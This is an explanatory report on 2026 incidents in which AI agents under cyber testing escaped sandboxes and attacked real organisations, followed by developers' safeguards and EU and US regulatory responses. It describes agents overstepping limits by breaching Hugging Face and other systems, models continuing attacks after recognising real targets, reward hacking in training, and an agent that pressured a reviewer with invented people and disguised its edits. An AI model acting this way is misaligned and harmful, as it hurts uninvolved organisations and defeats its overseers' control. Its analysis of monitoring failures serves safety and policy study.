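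The sandbox had no direct internet connection, and agents could install software only through an internal server that fetched it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this server and reached the internet from 8 July.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to their tasks. They used login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed and exploited flaws in its systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets on its live systems, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

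Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer concerned about its own data. It learned of its model's role only after agents attacked its own research systems and set off an alarm on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff recognised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

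OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May, an internal team saw an agent use the software server to exchange messages with other agents, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents crashed the server, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the server offline, blocked the known routes out and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents got out by a new route the next day.

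The sandbox's failure is easier to excuse than the response to the alarms, because an unknown flaw is hard to guard against. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some early signals. The safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

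The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Training had made matters worse. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating or for breaking into parts of its environment, and that such behaviour became more common as training went on.

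### Anthropic's models and four tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents within two days. In August they found a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had missed. They then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

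All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, which Anthropic used to measure hacking ability before release. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. They ran without the usual cyber safeguards but still had their safety training.

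| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
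| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

When Anthropic announced the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer. In early August, Meta reported a similar case in which a testing company's configuration error let a model under development hack an outside system, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

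Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It revised that view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

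When Anthropic restarted the research model's run from earlier points, the model continued its attack most of the time. These reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account, in which the model had stopped by itself. Anthropic had taken that as a tentative sign that newer models behaved better.

### AISI's own tests

In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The developers' cyber classifiers were switched off, and AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

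Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The difference is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not finish the task without going beyond its scope.

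In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, and after someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on alert people.

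The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow tests in real time.

Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident four days before the first of these actions. Anthropic had found its first incidents by 24 July but did not publish them until 30 July. If Anthropic had warned other testers immediately, AISI might have closed its connection in time.

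### What changed afterwards

OpenAI made the largest changes because it also had a more dangerous model in development. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber ability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development even if the company does not plan to release the model. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold.

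OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors examine a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work uses.

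Despite these measures, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated a full safety case, like those used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal to work towards.

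Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program), new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

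In November OpenAI set out its safeguards for each stage from research to public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a central halt order can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI took eleven days from the first escape to the alarm that led it to the cause. The faster alerts matter more, because if staff had paused the test an hour after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, the agents would have lost most of the 13 hours in which they extended their access. A quick alert helps only if someone is prepared to stop the test, as the alarm of 27 June showed.

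Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests too. It now uses a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also now asks organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run tests without internet access by default, check the sandbox before each test, monitor the model continuously and confirm that every task has a solution. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement could be false.

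Anthropic's tests on past incidents show why it needs more than one kind of monitor. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in every incident Anthropic tested. A separate monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

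### Why realistic tests are dangerous

Testers could avoid much of this danger by leaving the safeguards on. After the July incident, OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround its models in products, and found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But such a test would not measure a model's full ability, so a developer that relied on it might release a model with too little protection.

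All three organisations now take the alternative approach of leaving the model unrestricted and restricting its surroundings. This makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download tools. Testers can put the most useful tools inside the sandbox beforehand, but they cannot predict everything an attacker would look for. A sealed test may therefore somewhat underestimate a model's capabilities, and the developer should allow for this in its safety margin.

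Sandboxes also become less reliable as models improve, because a sandbox is software and the test measures how well the model breaks into software. The models that most need a strong sandbox are therefore the most likely to escape it. Anthropic's rules deal with this by having the model try to escape before the real test begins, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

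Some precautions barely make tests less realistic. Testers can tell a model which systems are off limits without reducing its skill, although the model may ignore the instruction. They can also remove impossible tasks, which give the model one reason to look for a way out of the test environment. However, testers need very hard tasks to measure the best models, and they cannot always tell whether a task is impossible or just too hard for today's models.

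Developers also run these tests so often that rare failures become likely. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. If that rate held elsewhere and the runs were independent, a programme of 10,000 runs would have a

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 35%

chance of at least one attack on a real organisation. Fewer runs would lower the risk but make the results less precise. Closing the connection would lower it much further, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended.

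Not testing would be even riskier, because staff would use the model, and customers might buy it, without anyone knowing what it could do. But outsiders bear much of the risk of tests whose results go to the testers. Hugging Face, the organisations that Claude attacked and the volunteer who rejected the malicious code had not agreed to take part in any test.

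## How the EU obtains access and enforces its rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to answer its questions and let it examine their models, and to fine those that refuse. The attacks by escaped AI agents that summer gave it an early reason to use these powers. By early December, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic several rounds of questions but had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

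### From a question to a fine

The Commission acts through its AI Office. Each of its main powers has its own article in the AI Act:

| Article | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Commission needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | The documents are not enough, or a systemic risk needs investigating |
| 93 | Request measures, up to withdrawing or recalling a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
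| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules or obstructed an earlier step |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three powers as designed to escalate in sequence. Under Article 91, the Office can request technical documentation, summaries of training data and Model Reports, but it sees only what the company has chosen to record. Article 92 lets the Office test the model directly. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt an evaluation.

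According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, the Commission can request a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative that foreign providers must appoint. The article does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can request measures to reduce such a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Yet the text attaches no such condition to the harshest measure, taking the model off the market.

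If the Commission wanted a developer to isolate its test computers from the internet, it would have to evaluate a model first or threaten a fine or a market ban. In practice, it would probably need an evaluation for the ban as well, because without one it would struggle to prove to a court that the ban was necessary.

The Commission can also negotiate with a provider by opening a "structured dialogue" before it evaluates a model or requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. This is quicker than litigation, but he warns that accepting vague assurances would show other developers that the Office is reluctant to confront them.

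A developer also has procedural rights, which come from the EU's general law on product checks. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* sets them out alongside the Act's explanation of them. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority decides against it, unless the matter is urgent. People may already be using the model during this period.

### How large a fine could be

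The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the limit is €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion. The 3% cap is lower than those under the EU's data protection law (4%) and its Digital Services Act for online platforms (6%).

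A fine of this size might not deter a large developer by itself. Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion expects €500 million in extra profit from launching a model two months early, and puts the chance of a maximum fine at 30%. The expected fine is €180 million, so launching early is still profitable on average. Losing access to the European market could cost much more. If a fifth of the company's turnover came from the EU, a six-month ban on all its models would cost it €2 billion in sales. A ban on one model would cost less, especially if customers could switch to another of the company's models.

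The Commission can fine a developer without proving that its model was unsafe. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

### What the 2026 amendments added

The official text shows no change to Article 93 from the July 2026 amendments, but the amendments did strengthen the AI Office's powers over AI systems built around models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, including on-site inspections and periodic penalties that build up until a company complies.

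The Office could therefore inspect a developer's premises in a case about its chatbot, but Articles 91 to 93 provide for no such inspection in a case about the underlying model. This division is awkward when the same company makes both. It matters a good deal for the summer's incidents because the evidence concerns how the companies ran their computers rather than any product.

The amendments also introduce a pre-release check for some AI systems, but there is no equivalent check for frontier models. If a system under the Office's supervision needs an outside conformity assessment, the Commission will be responsible for that assessment before the system enters the EU market.

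### Five months for Mythos, a week for Astra

Before August, the Commission could only ask for access. In the spring, OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber without being asked. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting as far as discussing access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesman avoided the question. He also gave no details of how European authorities would keep such a model secure.

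Pressure on Anthropic grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calling for ENISA to get access. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, and ENISA had access to Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic's first announcement by The Next Web's count. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September.

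The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. The five months are counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, but ENISA received its successor, Mythos 5, which was released in June. OpenAI was also sharing a model it already sold to the public, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations because of its capabilities. Even so, three months is a long wait for an agency whose job is to warn others about new threats.

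Neither case was a review before deployment. Astra was already on sale, and Anthropic's selected partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, so ENISA's findings could not affect the decision to release either model. They could still help defenders prepare and could support a later request for better safeguards.

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If the safeguards were on, ENISA would learn little about what someone who stole the model could do with it.

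The Next Web describes the tests as one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was meant to create, and cites Article 55. That article sets out the developer's duties, while Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to examine a model. Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission could compel it to. The Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the agreement, or what it would do if the tests uncovered a serious problem. The AI Office could at least treat such a finding as a reason to begin its own evaluation.

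### Enforcement from August to December

On 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. They were responding to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

The first formal requests followed in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name them, but said the Commission had left out companies it had been in close contact with for months. The Commission asked how developers protect their models against theft by people and AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and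 how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

These were general questions about each company's practices. In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The source for that account was Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which described the cases as an investigation.

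In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to the coverage summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. This problem extends beyond the incidents and could weaken every developer's safety case.

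On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the proceedings are best treated as a plan that could still change.

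Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had publicly used only Article 91. That is not especially slow for the Commission. After its rules for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months and against several other companies later. According to Christoph, none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI cases move at a similar pace, any fine for the summer's incidents would come in late 2027 or after, by which time both companies will have released much stronger models.

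### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic depend on whether the Act covers attacks that happened during tests, which is legally unsettled. Both companies can point to the exemption in Article 2(8) for work done before a model goes on the market. Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Constantin reports that lawyers consider the companies' testing outside the Act's scope for this reason.

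The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, a developer must also manage these risks while the model is being tested.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places a product on the market. Applying it to a model that never reached the market, he says, raises "complex interpretive questions".

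The answer may differ from model to model. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a test, and Anthropic also sold the model to the public. Once it was on the EU market, Anthropic had to assess its risks, and a test in which the model recognised a real target and carried on is relevant to that assessment. The Commission could therefore make its case without challenging the exemption, by examining what Anthropic did with the evidence before and after the launch. It would still have to account for Anthropic not discovering the incident until July.

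OpenAI's case is harder for the Commission because an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent on the open internet was operating in those conditions. But the Act defines such testing as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

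A better argument might focus on the company rather than the individual model. OpenAI sells other models with systemic risk, and its framework under the Code of Practice is supposed to cover the development of all its models. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would let the Commission treat the escape as evidence of poor risk management without claiming that the research model was a product. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission would have to trace the failure to a duty in the Act.

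*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. It sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act would cover them, tests those readings against the exemptions, and finds that the provisions can complement each other. This analysis helps the Commission most where staff use an unreleased model for ordinary work, and less where they only test it.

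OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August. The safety duties had applied for almost a year by then, so the companies can hardly claim that the rules were new. But they could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what they did before August.

Even if the Commission wins all these arguments, its strongest measure, withdrawing a model from the market, is of little use against a research model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as restricting internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act,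 is more confident that the Office has the legal powers it needs, but when he lists them, he refers to restricting or recalling models that are on the EU market.

### When a company must report an incident

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines for a first report:

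| What the model helped to cause | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadline for a breach is shorter than for a death, presumably because an attack may be ongoing and other targets may need a warning. A company must report even if it only suspects that its model was a cause, provided the link is reasonably likely. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing.

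The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, but its staff did not connect them with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. Under the Code, its five days to report would therefore have ended on 25 July. If the staff had noticed the escape and its consequences immediately, the report would have been due on about 13 July. Anthropic found its first three incidents by 24 July, so its deadline would have been 29 July at the latest, although some of the attacks were months old. A developer with poor monitoring therefore has more time to report, which delays the warning to the AI Office.

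OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share software. Independent security researchers made the incident public in September, saying that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

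Soares describes the RubyGems report as required by the Act. Euractiv is more cautious and says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. That caution seems justified, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds. The definition lists death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

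OpenAI therefore has a reasonable legal argument for a narrow reading, but that reading works badly for safety. Its agents were already reaching outside systems in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. A report could have led the AI Office to ask how the company contained its tests, even if the office could not yet compel an answer. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason. Under a wider duty, a small office could receive more reports than it can read, so a short form for minor cases would help.

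In September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, and OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reports. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found at the end of November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

### A small office that relies on companies' own statements

The AI Office began enforcement with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for each of the more than 30 companies that received the Commission's copyright requests, and the largest companies release several models a year. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the unit's size when enforcement began.

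The July amendments made the Office responsible for more AI systems. They also state that the Commission should give it enough money, equipment and permanent staff with technical expertise. But this statement is in the regulation's introduction, which explains the rules and is not binding, and it does not change the EU's budget procedure.

The Scientific Panel's 60 experts can make up for some of the shortage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Its members can warn of risks or test models on the Office's behalf, and their specialist knowledge helps in judging difficult test results. The Office still needs its own staff to read hundreds of pages of documents, follow up on incidents and argue with company lawyers.

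In November three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the organisations complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They called on the EU to develop the ability to check these declarations, for example those about computing power and test results.

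More staff would not solve all of this. Testing a finished model can reveal that a company understated the model's hacking ability, but not how much computing power went into training or whether the company's test computers were connected to the internet in July. The Office needs internal records to establish those facts, and the company selects which ones to provide. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps, and so do outside witnesses. Hugging Face has its own records of the attack, which the Commission can compare with OpenAI's account. The Commission has no such check when a model misbehaves without a victim noticing, as happened with Anthropic's tests.

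The European evaluation capacity planned for 2027 would help test finished models. Until then, the Office will have to choose its cases carefully.

### Pressure for stricter and for lighter enforcement

The letter calls on the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluations, market withdrawals and fines. Before enforcement began, other researchers and civil-society groups had urged it to act "with confidence and resolve", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Benifei wants the Office to have the political backing, money and expertise to act immediately.

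Some developers have also called for restraint in their own industry. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Days later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss how to pace the technology. But a Commission spokesperson responded to the call for new safeguards by saying that the EU already had "everything in place". If the EU adds no new safeguards, it will depend more on its existing powers and on the Commission's willingness to use them.

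The strongest pressure against enforcement comes from the United States. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. A large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both American, could provoke the same response. European governments have also agreed to relax parts of the AI Act to help their own companies compete, but they did not change the duties for the most capable models.

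The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November may make a confrontation less likely. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU hopes a weakened president and voters' anger at technology companies will make a global agreement on AI easier to reach. Trump can still threaten tariffs.

These pressures make binding commitments an attractive outcome for the first cases. The Commission could require regular outside checks that the computers used for testing are isolated, and OpenAI and Anthropic could accept because they have already promised much of this themselves. Neither side would have to risk a court ruling on the research exemption. But the exemption would remain unsettled for the next developer whose model escapes, and that developer might be less willing to cooperate.

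## How the US federal government delays or limits a release

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but in June 2026 its government went further than the European Commission has so far. It forced one developer to withdraw two frontier models, and two weeks later it persuaded another developer to hold back one of its own. Both interventions came within a month of an executive order that offered developers a voluntary process.

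### CAISI and its agreements with developers

CAISI tests commercial models for the federal government and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It depends on agreements with developers and cannot forbid a release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and renegotiated them to fit directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST cites no statute that requires a developer to hand over a model.

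Under the agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release for abilities that matter to national security, and it can continue evaluating them afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not yet released. NIST gave the total but no results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Some findings do become public. For example, a joint test with AISI placed China's Kimi K3 behind the leading American models. For an unreleased American model, the public depends largely on what the developer chooses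 to report.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order sets no threshold. It also leaves out other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

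The same agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consultative role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Under the order, government access lasts up to 30 days, counted back from the model's release to "other trusted partners". The law firm King & Spalding instead counts back from public release. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, which is 61 days before the public release. The order does not make clear when the period should begin if the developer has no partner stage.

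Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered only a week could still take part. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House cancelled a signing planned for 21 May because the president and his advisers had concerns and technology executives objected. The final figure is close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests for testing, but those 20 days do not include time for a government to decide how to respond to the results.

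The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join or the review is too short. It also warns that the federal systems used for the review could attract attackers because they would hold sensitive details about many models.

Under Section 3(c), officials cannot use Section 3 to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

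### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after releasing the two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company understood the concern to be the method Amazon researchers had found to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

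The dispute arose despite testing before the launch. The US government, AISI and private testers had worked with Anthropic and together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, but none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass was enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a new one.

The letter did not order Anthropic to shut the models down. It had that effect through a series of steps:

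1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses.
2. The department can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It can take effect immediately, without a public rule.
3. Export rules also cover some transactions inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country.
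4. Lutnick's letter treated access to a model over the internet as a release of the model. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before a foreign national could use it anywhere, even if that person worked for Anthropic.
5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A developer that already knew its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Export controls therefore stop a model's use in the United States only if the developer cannot tell which users are American. They are also poorly suited to preventing misuse by Americans, who don't need an export licence.

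### Whether using a model is an export

The department normally uses these letters to restrict sales to particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Lutnick cited a legal power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered users from every country, including close allies. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

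The fourth step is the harder legal problem. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. Harvard Law Review adds that someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights, architecture or source code.

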